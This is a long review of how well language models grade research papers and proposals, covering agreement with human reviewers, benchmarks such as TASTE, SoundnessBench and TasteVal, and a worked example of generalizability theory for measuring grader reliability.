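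Comparing scores with acceptance decisions raises a different problem because those decisions depend on the human scores. Baumann and colleagues examined 8,015 ICLR 2026 papers that had received at least one human review and at least one that a detector classified as AI-generated. Average human scores predicted acceptance with an AUC of 0.822, and average AI scores with an AUC of 0.710. The researchers conclude that human ratings are more predictive, which is true for forecasting a conference's decisions. But as a test of judgment, the comparison is tilted toward the humans. Only 21% of all the reviews were AI-generated, so the human averages usually rested on more reviews, and area chairs may also have given the human reviews more weight.

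The correlation also depends on the mix of papers. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), one review system's assessments of ICLR 2025 papers correlated with human scores at 0.61. When accepted and rejected papers were analysed separately, the correlation fell to 0.06 in one group and 0.37 in the other. Some drop is inevitable, as it was for the NIH applications, because human scores vary less within each group. But a conference choosing among papers that are all good enough to accept should expect a correlation nearer the lower figures. Samples with equal numbers of orals, posters and rejections raise the correlation, because they contain far more outstanding papers than a normal batch of submissions.

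### When a model grades the reviews

Some benchmarks use a model to grade the reviews themselves, so that model's reliability needs checking too. *PRISM* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model, to assess human and AI reviews of 600 papers. To check the model's assessments, 15 senior researchers judged the same extracted comments and claims for 25 of the papers.

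| What they judged | Possible answers | Kappa | Agreement within one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of a flaw | 2 | 0.33 | 100% |
| How specific the evidence is | 3 | 0.47 | 98.0% |
| Whether earlier work supports a claim about novelty | 5 | 0.33 | 75.7% |

The 100% for severity is uninformative because a flaw can only be critical or minor, so two graders can never be more than one step apart. Randomly chosen labels would also get 100%. On a three-point scale, the measure counts only a 0 against a 2 as a disagreement. Phan and colleagues cite these rates as evidence that the disagreements are slight, boundary cases, but calling a flaw critical when an expert calls it minor is the largest disagreement the severity scale allows.

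Kappa gives a better idea of how often that happens. If experts and the model both called 70% of flaws critical, they would agree on 58% of flaws by chance (0.70² + 0.30² = 0.58). A kappa of 0.33 would then mean they agreed on about 72 of every 100 flaws and gave opposite labels to the other 28.

The same kappa would mean fewer disagreements if one label dominated more heavily, as in the earlier pool of mostly 3s. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), pairs of experts judged whether individual review comments were correct. They agreed on 84.7% of human-written comments, with a kappa of 0.12, and on 87.6% of AI-written comments, with a kappa of 0.47. Those figures imply chance agreement of about 83% and 77%, so the experts must have used one label even more heavily for the human-written comments. PRISM reports only the within-one rate for severity, so readers cannot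 tell how often the experts and the model disagreed.

In PRISM, human reviewers identified more critical flaws in rejected papers than in accepted ones, while the output of the five automated systems was almost the same for both groups. Phan and colleagues conclude that current AI reviewers apply a uniform standard regardless of merit. But the systems they tested mostly run on small models, and the study measured features of the written reviews instead of overall scores. The larger models in the 300-paper comparison did separate accepted from rejected papers.

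Agreement is higher when graders answer a narrower question. In *PaperCritic*, Ryu, Cho and colleagues (2026) had three doctoral students and GPT-5.4 judge whether each of 226 criticisms of seven papers rested on correct premises and seriously threatened one of the paper's main claims. On average, the model's verdicts had a correlation of 0.624 with a student's, and two students' verdicts had a correlation of 0.597. The difference is too small to show that the model is better than the students, and results from seven papers are weak evidence that its verdicts are reliable on the thousand papers it later labeled.

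Ryu and colleagues used those labels to train a small reviewing model, PaperCritic-4B, and then had GPT-5.4 grade its reviews. This favors PaperCritic-4B, because one of the models that rewarded it during training had learned from GPT-5.4. They therefore repeated the grading with Gemini 3.8 Flash. PaperCritic-4B stayed ahead of its two strongest rivals, and its F1 fell slightly, from 45.1 to 44.4. But Gemini credited one rival, Claude Opus 5, with finding only 54.2% of the known serious flaws, compared with 73.8% under GPT-5.4.

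## Can models tell which research proposal is better?

Someone grading a proposal has to judge an idea that nobody has tried. In the most direct test, nineteen models predicted which of two AI safety proposals an experienced researcher prefers, and they did about as well as chance. They do better when they only have to spot unsound methods, and the best one beats human experts when it can run experiments and learn from them.

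### How TASTE chose its pairs

For TASTE, Baig and colleagues started with 93 proposals that professional researchers had written for a four-month fellowship at the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 read the proposals and wrote questions that could have motivated them. The team kept 45 questions, some of which it had written itself, and three model-written proposals for each question.

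Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them read each set of three proposals and scored it alone. They then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. They also marked their confidence in each set as weak, medium or strong.

Each test item is two proposals that the same researcher scored, and the higher-scored one is the correct answer. Baig and colleagues kept a pair only if the researcher was strongly confident in both scores after discussion and the scores were at least two points apart. This left 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so they capped each proposal at ten appearances. That left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. The two proposals answer the same question in 18 of these pairs and different questions in the other 74.

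To check the labels, the team compared them with the scores of the two researchers in the other discussion pair.

| Preferences checked | Agreement with the other pair |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| Final test pairs | 77% |

This is a stricter check than agreement within a group that has just talked. In the simulated NIH panels, discussion sharply raised agreement within each panel but not between panels. Discussion alone did not help here either. Agreement rose only among strongly confident researchers, from 59% to 68%, and that gain could be luck, because each figure comes from about 60 or 70 comparisons and has a standard error of about 6 points. When Baig and colleagues averaged the two partners' original scores instead of having them talk, agreement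 stayed at 57%.

The 77% therefore describes pairs that one researcher found easy, and researchers agree much less about ordinary pairs. In a separate exercise with no discussion or confidence ratings, researchers compared human-written proposals with model-written ones. Each kind won about half the time, and the researchers agreed only about half the time, so labels like theirs can't be used to tell a good grader from a bad one.

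The 77% is also imprecise. It excludes seven pairs on which the other researchers' scores were tied, leaving 85, and it could have been anywhere from 70% to 82% depending on which pairs the team removed to enforce the cap. For most pairs, the check may compare scores from different researchers, so differences in how harshly they score add noise. Agreement was 83% when Baig and colleagues used only the 50 pairs in which another researcher had scored both proposals.

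### Why the researchers disagreed

The team recorded the discussions and had Claude Fable 5, another Anthropic model, sort 129 disagreements by their main cause.

| Main cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as how well a technique will generalize | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know of earlier work | 9% |
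| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal answers the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

About a third of the disagreements come from misreading, missing knowledge or confusing text, and more time or clearer writing could prevent many of them. Another 44% come from differences in forecasts and values, which also divide peer reviewers. In one discussion, a researcher favored a proposal as a simple first step, while their partner disliked it for only doing what the question asked. They understood each other's reasons, but neither changed their ranking.

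These shares are approximate because a model wrote the summaries, drew up the categories and sorted the cases.

### Nineteen models and nineteen coins

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models at their highest available reasoning effort, with the researchers' rubric in the prompt. Accuracy averaged 52%, ranging from 41% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 60% for Fable 5.

A coin flip would be right on half of the pairs, give or take a standard error of

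√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 92) = 0.052, or 5.2 percentage points.

Fable 5 is 1.9 standard errors above 50%. For a single model chosen in advance, that would be suggestive, since a coin does that well about 4% of the time. But Fable 5 was the best of 19. The highest of 19 independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.84 standard errors above the mean, so the best of 19 coin-flippers should score about

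50% + 1.84 × 5.2 = 59.6%.

By the same calculation, the worst should score about 40.4%. The standard deviation of the 19 accuracies is 5.1 points, which is also close to the 5.2 expected from coin flips. The scores are therefore consistent with no model having any skill at this task.

Real models are less independent than coin flips, though, because they learn from overlapping data, several come from the same company, and all of them judged the same pairs. If their verdicts tend to coincide, there are fewer than 19 separate chances to get lucky, and the expected best score falls below 60%. That would make Fable 5's result a little more impressive, but it would also weaken the evidence from the other 18, because one unusual batch of labels could have lowered all their scores together.

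The repeated proposals make every score less certain. Four proposals appear in ten pairs each, or 40 of the 92 pairs, so a model that misjudges one of them can get most of its ten pairs wrong. In the extreme case, where all ten verdicts are right or wrong together, the standard error is 11.6 points instead of 5.2. The true figure is probably in between. On the 52 pairs without those four proposals, the accuracy of Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, falls from 56% to 40%, and Fable 5 gets 62%. The researchers' agreement drops to about 70%, so Fable 5's gap to them narrows from 17 points to 8, which is too small to distinguish from chance with 52 pairs.

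The models' ranking also depends on the prompt. The main results use the situational framing, which asks for a particular researcher's score. When Baig and colleagues asked for the model's own judgment, Claude Opus 5 rose from 51% to 62% and tied with Haiku 4.5 for first. TASTE is too small to rank models, but it is good evidence that most of them do much worse than the researchers on these pairs.

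Fable 5 became more accurate with more reasoning effort, which is the best evidence that it has some skill. Its accuracy rose from 48% at low effort to 60% at maximum effort, and from 46% to 58% when it scored one proposal at a time. No other model improved in both formats. A 12-point gain means 11 more correct pairs, which is 2.2 standard errors if Fable 5 changed its verdict on 25 pairs, but only 1.6 if it changed its verdict on 45.

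The two formats use the same proposals and labels, so they don't confirm the result independently. Fable 5 also stands out partly because it scored highest at maximum effort, so luck probably inflated its apparent gain. With the neutral framing, models generally gained less from extra effort. If more reasoning really improves a model's judgments, its score should show the same rise on new pairs.

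Newer models did not do clearly better than older ones. The seven released in July 2026 averaged 52%, compared with 50% for the five released before March.

### Where the models went wrong

Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities considerably, by an average of 25 points for Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max but only 4 points for Fable 5. Much of Qwen's change was variation between runs rather than a preference for first or second place, since its probability also moved by 16 points when Baig and colleagues reran the same prompt. Models that were more sensitive to order tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.46), even though the team averaged over both orders.

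A clearer problem was that models often judged proposals by how well they answered their motivating questions. The rubric told graders to ignore this, because every proposal answered its question well enough. When both proposals in a pair answered the same question, 42% of the models' written reasons were mainly about how well they answered it, compared with 5% when the questions differed. Fable 5 was right on 69% of pairs with different questions but only 31% of pairs with the same question.

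Hiding the shared question raised the accuracy of five leading models by an average of 17 points, but only to about 47%, which is still no better than guessing. The bias explains why these models did worse than chance on such pairs. One possible reason they scored below chance is that researchers mark down proposals that follow the question too closely, as discussed above, but with only 18 pairs this remains a guess.

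Models also seem to give the wrong weight to qualities they can partly judge. Baig and colleagues separately asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important, more tractable and more novel. The models' answers on importance correlated with their own overall preferences at 0.56 to 0.83, but with the researchers' labels at only 0.07 to 0.23. Their answers on novelty correlated with the researchers' labels at 0.36 to 0.51, but had almost no relation to their own overall preferences. A lab that wanted to predict these researchers' labels might therefore do better to ask a model which proposal is more novel than to ask which is better overall.

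The way the proposals were selected also makes the task harder. A Claude model wrote every proposal and discarded most of the early versions, and a model then picked the best of ten polished drafts of each remaining proposal. By the time the researchers read the proposals, most of the weaknesses that a model can easily notice were gone. Reviewers look unreliable when judging a shortlist for the same reason. TASTE therefore probably underestimates how well models would sort unfiltered proposals.

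### Objections to the labels

One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels, and that researcher and two others supplied 79. A model with sound but different priorities could be marked wrong on many pairs because it disagrees with one person's taste. The labels' 77% agreement with other researchers reduces this concern, since a purely personal preference would not find that much support. It doesn't eliminate the concern, because on 16 pairs most of the other researchers' scores favored the proposal labeled worse.

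The concentration of labels also gives models a way to score well without judging research. When Baig and colleagues added the rubric and examples of the researchers' earlier scores to the prompt, the accuracy of the model Kimi K3 rose from 59% to 66%. Given these examples, models often reasoned about the researcher scoring the proposal instead of the proposal itself. One model's reasoning included the rule that a certain researcher marks down projects that rely heavily on synthetic data. The team considered these rules of thumb flawed and left the examples out of the main test.

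Readers of the study have also questioned whether the researchers had enough time. The researchers spent 90 minutes reading and 60 minutes discussing each batch of 15 proposals, or ten minutes per proposal. That is short for a judgment about four months of work, and the frequency of misreadings suggests that some labels would change with more time. The models could not search the web for earlier work. TASTE also compares models working alone with researchers who had discussed the proposals with a partner. More reasoning effort, which might have made up for the lack of discussion, made no clear difference for most models.

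Each label records what a researcher prefers, and even unlimited time would not change that. Nobody has carried out the 50 projects, so a model that disagrees with the label might be right.

### Sound and unsound methods

SoundnessBench tests whether models can judge if a proposal's planned experiments could properly test its hypothesis, which is a narrower question than its general quality. Ho and colleagues took papers submitted to ICLR from 2022 to 2026 and had a model extract the plan from each one without its results. They kept 1,099 proposals whose soundness the conference's reviewers had largely agreed on, with 641 rated sound and 458 unsound, and dropped everything in between. Twelve models then classified each proposal, once with a standard prompt and once with a strict prompt that told them to reject anything not clearly strong.

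| Average of 12 models | Standard prompt | Strict prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Unsound proposals rejected | 26.0% | 80.1% |
| Sound proposals approved | 91.8% | 36.2% |
| Chance of picking the sounder of two | 59% | 58% |

The last row is the balanced accuracy, the average of the two rows above it. It equals the chance of choosing correctly between one sound and one unsound proposal, which puts the results on the same scale as those from TASTE.

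Ho and colleagues emphasize the first column, in which models approved 74% of the unsound proposals, and call this an optimism bias. The last row shows a more basic problem, which is that the strict prompt changed how many proposals the models approved but, on average, did not improve their ability to tell sound proposals from unsound ones. GPT-5.4 fell from 70% to 50% on this measure because it rejected everything under the strict prompt, while Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 63% to 69%. A lab can correct general leniency by moving the cutoff, as it can with lenient scores for finished papers, but this can't fix a model's weak ranking of the proposals.

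The ICLR reviewers had seen each paper's results, but the models had not. To check whether this was unfair, the team had one machine learning researcher judge each of 327 proposals from the plan alone. The models approved about 65% of the unsound proposals whether the reviewers' or the researchers' labels were used as the standard. The published percentages imply that the researchers agreed with the reviewers on about 260 of the 327 proposals, which gives them a 75% chance of picking the sounder of two. On the same proposals with the standard prompt, the 12 models averaged 59%, and the best, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached 69%.

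Models detect gross errors. When Ho and colleagues altered 100 sound proposals so that the experiments no longer fitted the hypothesis, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. GPT-5.4 has more trouble with the subtler flaws found in real submissions. Prior exposure to the papers does not seem to explain the results, since the error rate was similar on 2026 submissions that the models could not have seen in training.

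These scores are better than those on TASTE, but the tasks differ in difficulty. SoundnessBench compares the two ends of the range and covers only methods. A sound plan can still test something trivial, and much of the TASTE researchers' disagreement was about importance and novelty.

### Citations as the standard

Another approach is to check a model's choices against what happened later. *TastyBench* (Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) takes 38 papers from early 2024 on using reinforcement learning to improve language models, and ranks them by how many citations they gained per month. A model compares short descriptions of the papers' ideas in pairs, and an Elo rating turns its choices into a second ranking. The model's score is the correlation between the two rankings.

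Gemini 2.5 Pro reached a correlation of 0.525 when it had each paper's full introduction and methods. That means it put about 68% of pairs in the right order, but with only 38 papers, the true correlation could plausibly be between 0.25 and 0.72. The result also makes the model look better than it is, because introductions often discuss the findings and the model may have seen these well-known papers in training. Mahajan and colleagues conclude that models do not have superhuman taste, but they did not test people and are wary of claiming that models are worse.

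They also call citation speed a flawed measure. A paper can gain citations because of a fashionable topic or a famous laboratory as well as a good idea. Every paper on the list already had at least 20 citations, so the test leaves out the failures that a proposal filter most needs to catch.

### When experiments decide

Experimental results are a better standard where they exist. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well models choose experiments on eight machine learning problems, such as selecting training data. The model describes an experiment, a second model writes the code and runs it, and the first model reads the result and plans the next one. Each attempt can use one high-end processor for up to 40 hours. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, with the same coding model, and their best attempt on each problem was the baseline.

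The main measure is a compute multiplier. If the best expert needs 40 hours to reach a score that a model reaches in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3. Its 95% interval, 1.15 to 4.37, is wide because results varied enormously between problems, but it lies entirely above 1. The model's attempts cost $282 on average, against $9,123 for the experts, including their pay.

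This looks like the opposite of the TASTE result, even when the same models are compared. On four of the problems, Claude Opus 5 had a multiplier of 1.12, eight times Claude Opus 4.5's 0.14. On TASTE, Opus 5 scored 51% and Opus 4.5 scored 54%. Either general progress does little to improve the judgment that TASTE measures, or 92 pairs are too few to detect the improvement.

Feedback probably explains much of the difference. A model in TasteVal gets a score after every experiment, so a poor choice wastes a few hours but gives it information it can use. A model grading a proposal has one attempt and is never shown the outcome. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and the scores on those four problems, Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four problems are too few to establish the size of the drop, but its direction fits this explanation.

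They also ran a test closer to grading a proposal. Models read descriptions of 1,173 experiments, along with earlier results from the same attempt, and predicted each score. The simplest forecast is that the next score will equal the last one. The best models have eliminated about half of the avoidable error in that forecast, and models are improving steadily but slowly. The best models can therefore make useful predictions when the problem is fixed and they have recent results.

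TasteVal leaves out the choice of problem, which was central to the TASTE researchers' judgments. It also rewards skilled use of known methods. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 final solutions and found none with a component that was new to the literature. A model could therefore excel at TasteVal and still be unable to judge which of two safety projects deserves four months of work.

Matching experts and predicting outcomes are different abilities. A model that matched experts perfectly would repeat their mistakes, and TASTE would mark a model with better judgment wrong whenever it disagreed with them. A low score on TASTE therefore doesn't prove poor judgment. But better judgment is unlikely to explain scores near 50%, because the researchers' most confident preferences, which their colleagues shared three times out of four, would then have to be almost unrelated to which project was better.

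Only the results of carrying out the proposals could rule that out. Carrying out all 50 at the fellowship's scale, with two people spending four months on each, would take about 33 person-years.

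## How does generalizability theory divide up the variance in grades?

Researchers can measure how much a grade depends on the grader without carrying out any of the proposals. They have several models grade the same proposals with several prompts, run each query more than once, and measure how much the grades change when each condition changes. Generalizability theory uses these differences to estimate a variance component for each source. The resulting reliability depends heavily on which conditions are allowed to vary. In the invented example below, a grader has a reliability of 0.71 when only the run changes, but 0.35 when the model and prompt change too.

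### From one error term to several

Classical test theory, the older approach, splits an observed score *X* into a true score *T* and an error *E*:

X = T + E

Classical test theory combines the error from a harsh grader, an odd prompt and an unlucky random draw into a single term, *E*. Generalizability theory gives each source of error its own term. *An Overview of Generalizability Theory*, a training module from the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), writes this as X = T + E₁ + E₂ + ….

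In *My Current Thoughts on Coefficient Alpha and Successor Procedures*, Cronbach and Shavelson (2004) look back on coefficient alpha, a classical reliability formula that Cronbach published in 1951. (It is unrelated to Krippendorff's alpha.) Cronbach had planned companion formulas for other ways of repeating a test, but lost interest in them once he and his colleagues had developed generalizability theory, which covers several sources of error at once. They published the theory as a book in 1972.

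Brennan's *Generalizability Theory* explains the method with a hypothetical writing test in which several raters score students' essays on several topics. The students' ranking changes a lot from topic to topic (a variance of 0.15) but much less from rater to rater (0.04). The examiner should therefore add topics before raters, which a single error term would not have shown.

### The model for graded research

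When models grade research, the proposals take the students' place as the objects of measurement, and the facets are the model and the prompt. The study is crossed if every model grades every item with every prompt. Each grade is then a sum:

Xᵢₘₚᵣ = μ + νᵢ + νₘ + νₚ + νᵢₘ + νᵢₚ + νₘₚ + νᵢₘₚ + εᵣ

Here μ is the overall mean, and the subscripts stand for item, model, prompt and run. Each later term is a departure from what the simpler terms predict, and averages to zero. The terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the total variance.

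The table applies the equation to the Swahili proposal, which received a 3.40 in one run and a 2.90 in another. All the numbers in the table are invented, including the variances. The variances describe a whole pool of proposals and add up to 1.00. The overall mean is 3.0.

| Term | Meaning | Effect on the Swahili proposal's grade | Variance in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | How good the proposal looks across all models and prompts | +0.5 | 0.30 |
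| Model | How mild or harsh the model is in general | −0.3 | 0.10 |
| Prompt | How mild or harsh the wording makes models in general | +0.1 | 0.02 |
| Item × model | This model's particular reaction to this proposal | −0.4 | 0.20 |
| Item × prompt | This wording's particular effect on this proposal | +0.1 | 0.03 |
| Model × prompt | This wording's particular effect on this model | 0.0 | 0.02 |
| Item × model × prompt | A lasting effect of this exact combination | +0.2 | 0.08 |
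| Run noise | The luck of one random draw | +0.2, then −0.3 | 0.25 |

A model that is equally harsh on every project doesn't change the ranking, but an item-by-model interaction does. For example, one model might mark down every project that relies on synthetic data, and other models might not.

The mean plus the item effect is the universe score, the average grade a proposal would get across every acceptable model, prompt and run. For the Swahili proposal, it is 3.5. The universe score replaces the classical true score, but it may differ from the proposal's real quality because the item effect includes any bias that every model shares, such as a preference for length.

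Brennan leaves the investigator to decide which conditions are acceptable, and this takes some care when the conditions are prompts. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, requires all versions of a prompt to keep the same task or rubric, answer format and reasoning level. By that rule, TASTE's neutral and situational framings don't belong to one prompt facet, because they give the model different tasks. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, are stricter. They change only details, such as typos, line breaks and synonyms, and treat a restructured prompt as a new instrument. Two studies that both report a small effect of prompts may therefore have tested quite different kinds of prompt changes.

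### Two coefficients

The generalizability coefficient measures reliability for ranking. Its error term includes only the components that can change the order of the items, which are the interactions involving the item and the run noise:

relative error = 0.20 + 0.03 + 0.08 + 0.25 = 0.56

generalizability coefficient = 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.56) = 0.35

The dependability coefficient measures reliability for judging items against a fixed standard, such as funding everything that scores at least 3. Harshness matters here, so the error also includes the components for model, prompt and model by prompt:

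absolute error = 0.56 + 0.10 + 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.70

dependability coefficient = 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.70) = 0.30

Both figures are for one call, meaning one grade from one model with one prompt. The higher figure also assumes that the same model and prompt grade every proposal. If a lab sends each proposal to a randomly chosen model with a randomly chosen prompt, differences in harshness also affect the ranking, and reliability for ranking falls to 0.30. Something similar happens on a small scale when a model refuses a query and another model's grade is used instead.

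Authors don't always use these names the same way. Stanford AIMS Lab first defines the generalizability coefficient with all the variance in the denominator, which is Brennan's dependability coefficient for a single observation. Later in the same chapter, it uses Brennan's definition of the generalizability coefficient. To compare two studies, a reader should check which components each one counts as error.

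Item variance is not always signal. Messing mostly estimates the average score on a whole benchmark, so differences between items add uncertainty to that estimate. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) compares AI systems that answer the same questions, so the differences that matter are between systems. Neither study's percentages measure the reliability of grades given to individual proposals.

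### Fixed and random facets

A facet, such as the grading model or the prompt, is random if the models or prompts in the study stand for a larger set, and the investigator could equally well have used others from it. It is fixed if the investigator would use the same ones every time and wants conclusions only about them. Treating a facet as fixed counts the variance from its interaction with the items as signal instead of error.

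| What could change next time | Signal variance | Generalizability coefficient | Dependability coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, prompt and run | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Prompt and run | 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Run only | 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.03 + 0.08 = 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The grades are the same in every row, but the claim about them gets narrower. The 0.71 is a valid measure of how consistently this model with this prompt would rank the proposals if it graded them again tomorrow. A funder can learn little from it about whether another good model would agree, and a developer who quotes it as the grader's reliability is counting the model's peculiarities as merit in the proposals. Brennan gives a similar warning about the writing test, where fixing the essay topics raises the coefficient from 0.74 to 0.88 but rules out any conclusion about other topics.

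Researchers who study model graders differ on what to treat as random and what to treat as fixed. Messing treats prompts as random and models as fixed, because people usually pick a model on purpose. Anand generalizes over models and shows that the results depend heavily on which models are included. With six current models, the highest reliability that a single model could reach on one benchmark was 0.80. It fell to 0.60 when Anand added three more models, one of them deliberately weak. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) treats three prompting strategies as a sample of those in common use, though three is a small sample for that purpose.

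For research grading, treating the model as a random facet is usually better than treating it as fixed. A lab may intend to keep one model, but vendors replace their models every few months, and the lab wants to fund good proposals rather than ones that suit the current model.

### Estimating the components

A G study estimates the components from a batch of grades. Suppose five models grade 100 proposals with four prompts, three times each, which makes 6,000 grades. Analysis of variance calculates a mean square for each source, a measure of how much the average grades differ from one condition to the next. Mean squares also pick up variance from other sources, but in a known way:

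| Source | Expected mean square | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Run noise | N | 0.25 |
| Item × model × prompt | N + 3 IMP | 0.49 |
| Item × prompt | N + 3 IMP + 15 IP | 0.94 |
| Item × model | N + 3 IMP + 12 IM | 2.89 |
| Item | N + 3 IMP + 15 IP + 12 IM + 60 I | 21.34 |

N is the run noise and the other letters are the variance components. The multipliers count the grades behind each average. For example, each model grades each item 12 times, with four prompts and three runs. The analyst then works backwards:

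IMP = (0.49 − 0.25) ÷ 3 = 0.08

IM = (2.89 − 0.49) ÷ 12 = 0.20

I = (21.34 − 2.89 − 0.94 + 0.49) ÷ 60 = 0.30

The last line adds 0.49 back because the subtraction removes it twice. The components for model, prompt and model by prompt come from similar equations.

With only one run per cell (one combination of item, model and prompt), the first row of the table disappears, because no two grades share a cell. The second row becomes N + IMP, or 0.33, and any split of that 0.33 between N and IMP fits the data equally well. If a grade is half a point higher than the other terms predict, a single run can't show whether that combination always produces a high grade or that run was high by chance.

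Separating the interaction from the noise makes no difference for a single call to a randomly chosen grader, since both count as error. It matters when a lab decides whether to repeat its queries. More runs average away the noise of 0.25 but leave the interaction of 0.08, so an analyst who labels the whole 0.33 as noise will overestimate how much repetition will help.

Repeated runs help only if each one produces a new answer. Anand had models grade everything three times, but at first 99.8% of the repeats were exact copies, so the run noise appeared to be zero. The service that passed on the queries had stored the earlier answers and returned them again. Anand caught the problem because each answer carried an identifier.

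Temperature controls how random the draws are, and setting it to zero can mislead in a similar way. The model then takes the most probable fragment of text at each step, so repeated answers are usually almost identical. But Messing points out that the model may have been quite uncertain at each step, and that a long chain of reasoning can commit it to an unrepresentative early choice. Chance still affects the grade, but its effect now looks like a lasting effect of that item, model and prompt.

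The same difficulty, which NCME calls the "problem of one", affects any facet with a single condition. A study with one model can't separate the item component from the item-by-model component, so in the example its estimate of item variance would be 0.50 instead of 0.30. Most tests of a single grader have this weakness.

A study with only two or three conditions can estimate a variance component, but not precisely. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, simulated 200 studies in which a model graded 210 answers with three wordings of its instructions. The estimates of the wording component were accurate on average, with a mean of 0.177, but their standard deviation was 0.183. In the middle 90% of studies, the dependability coefficient ranged from 0.67 to 0.99. Grading more answers would barely improve precision, because each study would still have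 only three wordings.

Estimates of small variance components can come out negative, which is impossible for a variance, so analysts usually set them to zero. Many now use restricted maximum likelihood instead of mean squares, as Messing does, and the two methods give similar results when the data are balanced. *Knowledge without Wisdom* uses Bayesian estimates, which come with a range for each coefficient. That range is often more informative than the coefficient because most studies include few models and prompts.

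### What a reliability means for a pair of proposals

A reliability of 0.35 is hard to picture, but it can be converted into the chance of ranking two proposals correctly. Dunlap (1994), in *Generalizing the Common Language Effect Size Indicator to Bivariate Normal Correlations*, worked out the conversion for any two normally distributed quantities with correlation *r*. The chance that they put a random pair in the same order is

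1/2 + arcsin(*r*) ÷ π

with the angle in radians. East Carolina University's *CL*, a statistics handout, describes Dunlap's example of fathers' and sons' heights, which correlate at 0.40. If Joe is taller than Sam, Joe's son is taller than Sam's son 63% of the time.

If a grader's generalizability coefficient is *R*, its grades correlate at √*R* with the universe scores. Two equally reliable graders with unrelated errors correlate with each other at *R*. Therefore:

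chance that one grader orders a pair correctly = 1/2 + arcsin(√*R*) ÷ π

chance that two graders agree on a pair = 1/2 + arcsin(*R*) ÷ π

"Correctly" means in the order of the universe scores, which may differ from the order of real quality.

| *R* | One grader is correct | Two graders agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 60% | 53% |
| 0.35 | 70% | 61% |
| 0.54 | 76% | 68% |
| 0.75 | 83% | 77% |
| 0.90 | 90% | 86% |

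Even at a reliability of 0.75, the usual threshold for "good", a grader puts one pair in six in the wrong order. A single grader is right more often than two graders agree, because a mistake by either one can cause a disagreement.

Reading the table from right to left converts published agreement rates into reliabilities. In TASTE, researchers agreed on 53% of all preferences before discussion, which implies an *R* of about 0.09. After discussion, they agreed on 68% of the preferences they held with strong confidence, which implies about 0.54. Reviewers at 46 conferences put two papers in the same order 61% of the time, which implies about 0.34, the same as the average reliability that Bornmann and colleagues found for journal reviewers.

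The conversion assumes normally distributed scores, no ties and no selection among pairs. TASTE fits none of these assumptions well. Ties are common on its five-point scale, and excluding them removes the closest pairs and raises agreement.

The bigger problem with the 0.54 is how the pairs were selected. If two graders had an *R* of 0.35 and we kept only the pairs that the first grader scored two standard deviations apart, the second grader would agree on 70% of them. The formula would turn that 70% into an *R* of 0.59, though neither grader had improved. Keeping only pairs judged with strong confidence has much the same effect, so 0.54 overstates how reliably the researchers would rank ordinary proposals. It is also imprecise. Given the sampling error in the 68%, *R* could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8.

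Two runs of the same grader violate the assumption that errors are unrelated. In the invented example, the two runs would agree on 75% of pairs, while two graders with different models and prompts would agree on 61%.

### Classical coefficients can describe the wrong thing

Classical coefficients are still appealing because many can be calculated from one set of grades, without knowing the correct grades. Zhu tested what they show about a model grader, using 210 short answers to science questions. Each answer contained a known selection of points from a ten-point checklist, so the correct verdict on every point was certain. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged which points each answer contained. On the 180 answers with usable output, it got 4.7% of its verdicts wrong, almost always by accepting a missing point.

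KR-20, a version of Cronbach's alpha for yes-or-no scores, was 0.5223 for Haiku's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones. A perfect grader would have looked about as unreliable as Haiku, because KR-20 measures whether the points on the checklist rank the answers consistently. In simulations with Haiku's error rate, Zhu raised KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68 just by making the answers more varied in quality.

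The coefficients 0.5223 and 0.5231 are nearly equal partly by coincidence. Haiku's errors clustered in certain answers and questions, which raised its coefficient. Errors scattered at the same rate would have lowered it to about 0.47. This strengthens Zhu's argument, because a grader can look more reliable when its errors cluster.

Zhu found a similar problem with a version of the dependability coefficient for pass marks. The pass mark was five points, and Haiku made the right decision on 93% of answers, but the coefficient was 0.60. For the correct verdicts, the coefficient was only 0.54. It compares squared distances from the pass mark and treats the ten points as a sample from a longer list, so it doesn't estimate how many decisions are right.

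These results come from one model and artificial answers that repeat the checklist's wording, so the error rate is weak evidence about grading research. The argument about what the coefficients measure doesn't depend on that rate. Goel and colleagues also score research plans on ten requirements, and a KR-20 calculated from those verdicts would have the same flaw.

Zhu proposes comparing the grader with correct answers or varying the grader. Only the second, a G study, is possible for research proposals. Its coefficients still depend on the pool of proposals. In the invented example, halving the item variance would lower the generalizability coefficient from 0.35 to 0.21. A study should therefore report the variance components along with the coefficient.

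### Item response theory

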